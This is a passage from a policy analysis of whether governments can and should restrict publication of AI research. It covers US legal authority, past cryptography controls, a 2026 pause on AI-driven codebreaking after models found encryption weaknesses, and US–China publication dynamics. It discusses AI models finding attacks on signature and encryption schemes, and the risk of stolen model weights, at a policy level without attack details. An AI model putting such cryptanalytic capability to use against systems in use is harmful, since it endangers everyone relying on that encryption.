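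The president could not create a Restricted Data category for AI without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher find no existing law that lets an agency classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to support its 2023 order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defense, so it is a poor basis for keeping research from the public.

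Even with authority from Congress, an agency might act too slowly. A significant regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review. That is about eight months, not counting drafting, and some insights would no longer be secret by then. Congress could waive these steps, or avoid them by passing a born-secret statute, which would apply to each new discovery automatically. But researchers and prosecutors, rather than an agency, would then have to work out which discoveries the statute covers.

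### What the government can already do

The U.S. government can already bar private inventors from disclosing their inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure might harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, and an inventor who violates it can go to prison for up to two years. An order lasts one year in peacetime, but officials can renew it indefinitely. In 2017, 5,784 orders were in force. Most new orders concern inventions made for the military or other federal agencies, and historically only about a dozen a year have applied to private inventors with no government ties.

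These orders reach only people who apply for a patent. A developer can avoid them by keeping a method as a trade secret or by publishing it online before an order can be issued. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) therefore expected secrecy orders to play only a small part in AI governance, though they thought some might already exist.

| Power | What it can reach | What it misses |
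|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Work by or for the government | Independent private research |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications | Papers and trade secrets |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology and, on the Commerce Department's 2026 reading, use of a model | Published information |
| Visa vetting | Foreign researchers who want to enter the country | Citizens and research done abroad |
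| Voluntary review before publication | Papers that authors choose to submit | Papers from everyone else |
| Defense Production Act | Materials and services for national defense | Publication of research |

Fischer and colleagues ranked ten policy tools by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security. They put a born-secret rule last and called it highly improbable, because the government had no obvious motive for one and many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

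Officials plainly want more control over some AI research, so it is no longer convincing to say that they lack a motive for classifying it. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the government had already used export controls to restrict access to models. In December, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the National Security Agency might require clearances for AI work on cryptography and a first look at the findings. VandeHei reports that the administration had asked developers to pause such work. So far officials have relied on export law and private requests, which avoid a court ruling on classification but leave outsiders unable to tell what the government has restricted.

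### What a narrow category might contain

A statute would have the best chance in court if it covered information that is unpublished, directly dangerous and easy to recognize. Detailed methods for training a model to design biological weapons would probably qualify. Methods for training models to attack computer systems are a harder case, because defenders use the same skills to find flaws and fix them.

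The complete recipe for an automated AI researcher is another candidate for classification, because it would be so valuable to a rival. But the harm from disclosing it would be less direct, and a definition broad enough to cover different designs might also cover the coding assistants that companies already sell.

According to congress.wiki's summary, a 2025 bill in Congress would have an agency identify which parts of AI development, such as model weights and core insights, would do the most harm if stolen. The bill would also require a plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government, but it would create no new rules or enforcement powers. If the government ran such a project, it could classify the methods without an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act.

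General efficiency methods would fit poorly in a narrow classification category, because they have civilian uses almost everywhere and do harm only through what people build with them. The best candidates are methods whose benefits appear only in very large training runs. Few developers can test such methods, and a measured gain at that scale could give the law a clear threshold. But these developers already have commercial reasons to keep the methods secret. For them, classification would mainly add clearances, prison terms for leaks and the loss of many foreign staff. Classification would matter more to researchers who want to publish, who also have the strongest First Amendment case against it.

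## Government limits on cryptography research, 1975 to 2026

Governments trying to keep nuclear secrets could also rely on the scarcity of plutonium. Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, has no similar physical constraint, because anyone who learns a new way to break a code can try it on a computer. The US government has tried to limit civilian work in this field twice, from the 1970s to 2000 and again in 2026. Both attempts test whether a government can contain purely mathematical knowledge long enough to matter, as the third premise requires. The main actor both times was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's communications.

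### From the 1970s to 2000

In 1975 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, that only the NSA had authority to fund research on codes. The foundation could find no law that said so. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a society of engineers that publishing papers on cryptography could violate arms export law. Three MIT researchers had just invented RSA, an encryption method still in wide use, and had offered their report to readers of *Scientific American*. They held the copies for several months while lawyers considered the warning, then mailed them and published the paper. In 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on two private encryption inventions, but lifted both within months after the inventors protested publicly.

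In 1981 a study group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the National Security Agency before publication but could ignore its requests. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Someone with a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Controls on software lasted longer. US law treated encryption programs as munitions, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding one of the 128-bit keys used in the American version of the Netscape browser took up to 2^88 times as many guesses. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days by trying keys on idle computers. The rules exempted books, so supporters of the free encryption program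 PGP printed its source code in books, took them to Europe and scanned them to recreate the software.

In 1993, the government also proposed a substitute, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held spare keys (Castro 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually gave up the plan.

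Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued in 1995 because the State Department required an arms export license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed, ruling two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the case left no binding appeals ruling. The new rules let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying the government.

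### How much delay the controls bought

The objections to academic papers delayed public knowledge by months at most. Researchers abroad already had the algorithms, so export controls could not hide them, but for most of a decade the controls kept strong encryption out of much of the American software sold overseas. They also weakened security in the United States. Many web servers kept supporting the weak export versions, and in 2015 researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could trick modern connections into using them.

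Secrecy lasted much longer when outsiders did not know there was anything to find. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at Britain's codebreaking agency GCHQ, devised a method equivalent to RSA about four years before the MIT team. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted version. They designed the future US encryption standard to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990.

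Governments have kept mathematical discoveries secret for years. But secrecy was easier in the early 1970s, when few people outside government worked on codes. IBM could also hide the attack it had discovered without leaving users exposed, because the new encryption standard already resisted it.

### HAWK

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or released a program. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in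 usage costs. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker can recover the secret key by finding unusually short distances between points, using an algorithm that works on one block of dimensions at a time. The running time grows roughly as

T = 2^(cb)

where b is the block size and c is a constant. According to The Hacker News (2026), the new attack approximately halves the block size an attacker needs. Halving b takes the square root of the running time, so a key meant to withstand 2^128 steps would withstand only about 2^64. To restore the original security, HAWK's keys would have to double in size.

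HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on July 29. They were an international team that included researchers at two Dutch institutions, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). No production system used HAWK, so publishing the attack put nobody at risk. If the flaw had become public after companies had built HAWK into their products, they would have had to replace it while attackers had access to the paper.

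### The pause and the joint statement

The findings from later in 2026 concern encryption that people already use. Most public information about the NSA's response comes from a December 6 Reuters report, republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
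|---|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts AI codebreaking research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google brings its own almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes research on lattices | Published papers |
| December 2 | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed weaknesses in some encryption | Official statement |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic say their researchers separately found weaknesses | Joint statement |
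| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering new rules | Unnamed sources |

The November 30 papers describe a quantum attack on certain lattices, but the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer. It is separate from the weaknesses the agencies announced two days later. Anthropic shared the work with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it.

The official announcement did not name the weak algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods it does not currently approve for those networks, but it did not say that anyone had broken them.

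In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies say they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's new post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop attacks on widely used encryption.

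The statement does not mention a pause. Reuters' sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped AI codebreaking research at the NSA's request. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided it gets to set the terms for such work. Constantin recounts that The Information and The New York Times had already reported parts of the story. Some kind of pause therefore seems likely, but how much research it covers is unclear.

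The proposed rules are less certain still. According to the same unnamed sources, the NSA is considering three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far commercial users can go in looking for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have already adopted a version of the second measure. The reports describe a request, not an order, although Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has "shut down" the companies' research.

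Outsiders have tried to work out which encryption is weak, and Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, collects their clues. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the two main kinds that protect web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that doesn't need a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that someone had broken P-256, the most common of those curves, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. An attack can count as a break if it is faster than trying every key, even if it would still take far too long to use.

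VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. That would fit Schneier's tip if the companies have found a better method but not used it against a real key.

### Why stop the research

The main argument for a pause is that the world needs time to replace weak encryption. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to move those systems to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST may retire older encryption sooner and that Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256.

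Replacing vulnerable encryption protects only future messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption, and nobody can re-encrypt those copies. Delaying an attack would keep them unreadable for longer, which helps most with secrets that soon lose their value.

The other concern is theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If the companies have found weaknesses but not built practical attacks, a thief would still have to build them.

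But a thief could steal the model instead. Once a model can find such attacks, anyone with its weights and enough chips can use it to look for more, and the HAWK attack cost only about $100,000. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that because developers are still training better models, breaking encryption keeps getting easier even if none of them work on it.

Mowshowitz thinks the pause gains between a few months and a year or two, depending on how far behind other developers are and what they do when they catch up. If the American models became able to find the weaknesses in August 2026, a rival four to eight months behind would reach the same level between December 2026 and April 2027. A rival one year behind, which is Mowshowitz's own guess, would reach it in August 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic could finish most or all of their migration before then, but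 the government's deadlines are years away.

August is only an assumption, based on VandeHei's report that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem since the summer. The more important limitation is that an American pause can only stop a rival from getting the result sooner through an American company, and cannot slow the rival's own research.

### Why continue it

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which supports that view, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Rivals also now know that there are weaknesses to find, whereas before 1990 they did not know there was a technique like differential cryptanalysis to discover.

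Some of that knowledge came from the government itself. To get weak encryption replaced, officials have to tell people what to replace, and Valsorda used that information to infer the likely attack. A vaguer warning reveals less but makes it harder to respond well. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush the change, which could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems offline. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

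Defenders also need codebreaking research to decide what to trust next. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattices, and Anthropic said its November research lowered its long-term confidence in one broad type, structured lattices. That work does not threaten the standards today. But if the leading companies stop attacking codes while everyone moves to the new standards, a flaw in them may stay hidden until the move is complete. Altman noted that designing strong new algorithms requires looking for attacks, many of which may also work on older algorithms. A rule that allowed defensive research but not codebreaking would therefore be hard to apply.

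The pause also hurts the companies. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The other source said some foreign cryptographers at American companies might lose access to their own work if it is classified.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, wants researchers to keep making discoveries but delay disclosing them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers when a discovery threatens systems in use. This would give defenders early warning and time to act, and it is close to how Anthropic handled the lattice papers. However, the companies would have to protect finished attacks from foreign intelligence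 services, and they are not yet secure enough to do that reliably.

A first-look rule is hard to accept without safeguards because the NSA both breaks and protects codes, and it may want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. Castro cites the agency's influence on Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating cryptographic keys that NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In the current case, the NSA did warn the public, and faster than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. If the rule set a deadline for telling the people who have to fix the weakness, disclosure would depend less on the agency's goodwill.

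On balance, Goldwasser's approach seems better than a long pause for most codebreaking research. A short pause is easier to justify for the last step, turning a known weakness in encryption that is in use into a practical attack. By then, defenders know enough to start replacing the encryption, and they gain little from a working attack that someone could steal.

### What carries over to efficiency methods

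An attack on a code threatens an identifiable group, the people who use that code, and they can protect themselves by switching to a different one. Keeping the attack secret can therefore protect them until they have switched. Researchers warn those responsible for the encryption, wait for them to replace it, and then publish.

A method that makes AI training cheaper doesn't threaten one particular target, and no software update can stop it from helping a hostile state or a criminal group, so there is no clear date when publishing it becomes safe. Secrecy may stop being useful because the method becomes obsolete or rivals find it, but that would not mean secrecy had achieved its purpose. A government could use the delay to prepare for more capable models in general, for example by fixing software flaws, but that task is much less specific than replacing P-256, and it is harder to tell when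 it is finished.

One objection to secrecy is that if American companies stop looking for flaws in encryption, the people who rely on it stay exposed without knowing it. This objection is also weaker for efficiency methods, because ending the search for cheaper training methods would slow progress but wouldn't leave anyone with a hidden flaw in something they use. Because most efficiency methods take large training runs to test, secrecy might last longer for some of them than for a new attack on a cipher.

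Some supporters of AI regulation see the pause as a precedent. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote, "So it turns out that we can regulate math." Another commentator, Evan Miyazono, wanted security clearances for all research that makes AI more capable. Mowshowitz agrees that governments can largely restrict this kind of mathematics in practice.

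If the reports are right, the NSA persuaded three companies to stop a line of research without a new law, which is evidence that a government can influence what the leading developers work on. But the companies could stop codebreaking research without giving up much revenue, whereas efficiency research is central to their business. Pausing it would affect most of their technical staff, and each company would worry that its competitors were quietly continuing.

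The pause is also better evidence about controlling who does research than about containing knowledge. Its effect depends on few organizations having models that can find these attacks, and it will shrink as more developers build such models. That strengthens the case for guarding the weights of research-capable models first.

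## Restricting publication while rival states publish

The NSA could ask three American companies to pause their codebreaking research, but it cannot expect the same of a company in China or France. Any limit on know-how that one government adopts alone has this gap. The proposal's fourth premise is that such a limit works even though others publish.

Unilateral restriction means that a state limits what its companies and researchers may publish or transfer, whatever other states allow. In this debate, the restricting state is usually the United States and the rival is China, whose leading developers now publish more than their American competitors about how they build their models.

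### What rival publication defeats

A government might restrict publication to keep a lead over a rival state, to deny methods to criminals and terrorist groups, or to slow AI development everywhere. If rival states keep publishing, they undermine the first aim much less than the other two.

If American developers keep their new methods secret and Chinese developers publish theirs, the Americans can use both sets of methods, while the Chinese can use only their own. The American advantage shrinks whenever a Chinese team rediscovers a secret method, whether or not the team publishes it.

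A criminal group needs only one developer, anywhere in the world, to publish a dangerous method. If five foreign developers could each work out the method, and each independently had an even chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that none would publish is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, describe a similar problem in AI development, the unilateralist's curse. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to build and release something dangerous. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 kept its lead over DeepSeek for about four months, but DeepSeek then published R1's method for anyone to read.

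Secrecy is also a poor way to slow the whole field, because the companies that discover a method keep using it. It slows only the companies behind them, until someone else publishes the method. To slow the frontier, a government would have to restrict research as well as publication, and if it did so alone, developers in other countries could take the lead.

### A simple model of the delay

How much a national lead could gain depends on how many important insights the restricting state produces and how many of them the rival gets anyway. A rough estimate of the delay is

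D = h × q × T

Here h is the share of key insights that originate at home, q is the chance that the rival does not get a given one anyway, and T is the period considered. As an illustration, if h is 0.6, q is 0.3 and T is 12 months, then

D = 0.6 × 0.3 × 12 ≈ 2.2 months

At the end of the year, the rival lacks 18% of that year's key insights. In the model, this equals 18% of a year's progress, or a delay of about 2.2 months. If only 30% of insights originate at home, the delay falls to 1.1 months.

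These inputs are invented, but the chance of 0.3 is plausible. If insights appear evenly through the year and the rival takes W months on average to get each one, with a constant chance per month, the chance that it still lacks a given one at the end is

q = (W / T) × (1 − e^(−T/W))

For a 12-month period, q is 0.3 when W is about 3.75 months, close to the four months between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Under the formula, q falls as the period gets longer, so the delay doesn't keep growing.

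| Period | Chance the rival lacks an insight at the end | Delay if 60% originate at home | Delay if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.50 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 12 months | 0.30 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 24 months | 0.16 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Putting 24 months into the first formula while leaving q at 0.3 would give 4.3 months, almost double the correct delay. The delay levels off at the home share multiplied by the average wait, which here is 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25 months. A state that restricts publication for ten years therefore keeps a lead of a little over two months, rather than gaining another two months every year.

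Nobody has measured the home share for today's frontier methods. Barnett's catalog gives a rough ceiling for older, published methods. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations behind V3, so the American share was at most 71%. The model also treats insights as equally valuable, although a rival would be much worse off without the Transformer than without a slightly better way of encoding word order.

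The larger problem is that a publication rule affects only insights that somebody would otherwise publish. If American companies already keep half of the important ones secret, the rule adds about 1.1 months instead of 2.2. Criminal penalties or stricter security, if added to the rule, might also reduce leaks of the insights that companies already keep secret.

### What to subtract

Restricting publication can also shrink a state's lead. Its rivals may stop publishing, some of its researchers may leave for places where they can publish, and its unpublished methods may improve more slowly than public ones because outsiders can't work on them. For example, less than two months after DeepSeek published R1, outside researchers released *DAPO*, which improved on R1's training method.

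Suppose that China produces 30% of key insights and stops publishing in response, that American research runs 5% slower without outside scrutiny and improvements, and that departures slow it by another 3%. These figures, like the earlier ones, are hypothetical.

| Effect in the first year | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|
| China misses American insights | +2.2 months |
| Americans miss Chinese insights (0.3 × 0.3 × 12) | −1.1 months |
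| Less outside help with American research | −0.6 months |
| Departing researchers | −0.4 months |
| Net effect | +0.1 months |

The gain from restricting publication levels off, but slower research sets the restricting state back by about another month every year. On these numbers, the policy starts to reduce the American lead after about 14 months. If China kept publishing, the net gain would be 1.2 months in the first year, and the policy would not become harmful for a little over two years. A short restriction is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one, and how long it helps depends heavily on whether China would respond by closing its own research.

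### Who publishes now

American companies have narrowed what they publish without any law requiring it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 explained how the model was built, though the company kept the weights. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, and in 2024 it withheld the training details of o1. Wasil and colleagues cite two other signs of this change, both from early 2023. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry might have to end its culture of publishing findings openly, and Anthropic wrote that it rarely published work on capabilities, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

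American AI companies were keeping even their less advanced models closed by August 2026, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). There are exceptions, such as the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The companies still publish much other research, including OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts and pretraining losses and Anthropic's work on lattices. They mainly hold back the details of how they train their best models.

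Chinese developers release much more of this. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and V4 along with papers on their methods, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3. But these releases leave out some of what is needed to reproduce the models, since DeepSeek withheld R1's training data and fine-tuning code.

Openness has commercial advantages for a company that is behind. Webster notes that releasing models openly brings Chinese startups attention when they need investment and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, and open weights let other people run the models on their own machines. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may appeal to a government that resents chip controls. These reasons for openness would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead or had enough chips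 to serve the world itself.

Other countries have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the models' wide adoption may change whose technology the world relies on. American companies also build products on them, so the United States too would lose something if Chinese publication ended.

### China's turn toward control

China has also started to consider limits. A revised government framework on AI safety contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). One risk is that a flaw in an open model spreads to systems built on it.

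In June and early July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offense and restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups (republished in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that officials consulted companies on limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models online.

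One concern among Chinese authorities, according to The Straits Times, was that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese software. They had also acted to keep companies and people in China. In April, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. The newspaper also reports that China has expanded travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies.

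On July 17, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability and for better measures against loss of control. Some observers thought Xi had decided in favor of open weights, but Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and had not decided how to balance them. Leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no official pressure to close their models, though Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* warns that support for open weights may be less durable than they believe.

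### The October proposal

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal, Announcement No. 48, includes 23 AI technologies concerning large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington.

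The prohibited list would cover the most sensitive items, including the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data and AI methods for generating malicious code and changing its form. The ministries would restrict AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws, requiring exporters to get a license. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities could also face restrictions. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters, while Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion.

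How strictly the draft treats a restricted AI technology depends on how a company shares it, as the Commerce Ministry's published answers explain.

| How the company shares it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The technology is already public through papers or open-source releases | No control |
| A new open-source release | Automatic license |
| Foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
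| The company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license may be available |
| The company installs the model locally for use abroad | License required |

The ministry says automatic licenses would let companies export almost as soon as they file. The ministry would also grant these licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards.

The Chinese draft is milder than what officials reportedly discussed in the summer, because it allows foreigners to keep downloading open weights. Unlike the American letter to Anthropic, which treated use of a model as an export, it generally does not restrict online use and instead controls the movement of the underlying technology. It covers more know-how than the American weight rule of January 2025 did, but both exempt what is already public.

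The draft's size threshold is weakened by better methods that let smaller models do the same work. V4.1-Flash's base model, for example, matches V4-Pro's with a third of the parameters. The capability test may cover some models that fall below the size threshold. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalog once they are no longer advanced, much as the American rule's threshold could rise.

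One part took effect immediately. Until the revised catalog is in force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them overseas. This suggests that registration had not become a ban, though two registrations in the first week are little evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

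Public comments closed on November 15. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalog by early December, so the registration rule probably still applies. Whatever the ministries decide, companies now have to report some transfers that they could previously make without reporting. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting open models flow for now while making clear that it can stop them.

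### The case for acting alone

Supporters of an American restriction can argue that it would not cut off American access to Chinese research. If Chinese companies publish because openness brings them customers, investors and staff, they will probably continue whatever American researchers do. American companies have withheld their best training methods for years, and Chinese companies have kept publishing. If Beijing stops its companies from publishing for its own security reasons, American openness will not have prevented it.

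Another reason to withhold a finding is that, as Wasil and colleagues point out, a developer can release it later but cannot take it back once it is published. When nobody knows how dangerous a method is, waiting a few months preserves both options. They also argue that a larger lead could give the leading developers time for safety work and make them feel less pressure to cut corners, provided that those developers are careful.

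A two-month lead could be valuable at the right time, such as when only American companies had automated AI research. The delay could also be far longer than in the example if the rival needed a year to work out how to build an automated researcher.

All this supports temporarily restricting publication of a few methods that a rival would struggle to rediscover. But such a restriction would only help preserve a lead, and the government would have to recognize those methods before their discoverers publish them.

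### The case against acting alone

Opponents can reply that a publication ban would do the most damage to open research, where the United States has the least to protect. Leading American companies already guard their training methods, so the ban would largely affect researchers who publish because they want others to use and test their work. Those researchers could still read Chinese papers but could not publish their own improvements. Over time, more of the public research that students and startups learn from would be Chinese.

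Some assumptions behind earlier arguments for secrecy are also outdated. Wasil and colleagues wrote that scientists in authoritarian countries would find it hard to discover leading insights themselves, because so much of the top talent was in the United States and Britain. Since then, Chinese developers have produced GRPO and several memory-saving architectures. As more of the important insights come from China, the home share in the model falls, and so does the benefit of an American restriction.

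China could also retaliate. In August 2020 it added AI technologies, including personalized recommendation, to its restricted list. This came three weeks after President Trump signed an order against TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, though the timing does not prove that the order led to the restrictions. After China's October 2026 proposal, the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might soon respond with restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026).

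The evidence favors the opponents on general efficiency methods. The illustrative gain is about two months before subtracting any drawbacks, while the best Chinese models are already four to eight months behind and American companies have many more chips. A state acting alone cannot keep published methods from criminals or slow the whole field, so the fourth premise holds only for the national lead, and only for a limited time and a short list of methods.

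### What reciprocal restraint would require

Two states could keep a method from criminals if both held back from publishing it, which neither can do alone. Whether they would hold back depends on how much each gains from publishing. Suppose publishing a method brings a state's developers a benefit of 2, in attention, customers and recruits. Once anyone has published it, criminals can use it, which does a harm of 5 to each state. The table gives one state's result for each combination of choices.

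| | The other state withholds | The other state publishes |
|---|---|---|
| This state withholds | 0 | −5 |
| This state publishes | −3 | −3 |

Each state does better by withholding if the other withholds, but by publishing if the other publishes, because the harm has then already occurred and publishing still brings a benefit. Restraint can therefore last if each state trusts the other, but it collapses once either expects the other to publish. If the harm were only 1, each state would do better by publishing regardless of what the other did. Most efficiency methods probably resemble this case, because they are commercially valuable and rarely dangerous by themselves. Methods for producing malicious code are better candidates for restraint. The example leaves out the states' rivalry, which gives each another reason to keep its methods secret.

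The two governments have some common ground. The Commerce Ministry justifies its control on malicious-code technology partly by the danger of criminals or other non-state groups obtaining it. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods of attacking encryption. Both countries could agree to keep such detailed methods out of papers and open-source releases without restricting general efficiency research.

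To keep methods secret, the United States and China would need an agreed definition of the covered methods, precise enough for researchers to follow without revealing the methods themselves. Other countries with capable developers would have to join, because a single French or Canadian paper could make the methods public. Each state would also have to be able to stop its own developers from publishing. Webster thinks China plainly can, but US courts might not allow it.

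Publication is fairly easy to monitor, because outsiders can use a paper or a set of weights only if they can find it. Each government could watch for releases from the other country and complain about them. Private use is much harder to observe. China could stop its companies from publishing a method and still let them share it with each other or the army, and the United States could do the same. An agreement on publication could therefore help keep methods from criminals, but it would not assure either government that the other had slowed down.

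A violation could not be undone, so the agreement would work better if it covered a series of future discoveries rather than a single secret. A government that broke it over one method would then risk losing cooperation on the next. The states could also reduce the temptation to publish. Wasil and colleagues propose that developers store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, so that researchers could later prove they made a discovery first.

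No such agreement exists. According to Chan, China and the United States had been making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security when China announced its proposal in October. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the uncontrolled spread of AI technology. The notification system could give officials a way to raise a dangerous release, but it would not commit either country to stopping its developers from publishing.

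## What restriction costs science, safety research and public oversight

The fifth premise is that restriction does more good than harm. Strict secrecy slows work inside the leading companies, but much of the harm falls on people outside them, including university researchers, foreign scientists and anyone trying to check what the companies are doing.

### American policy on open research

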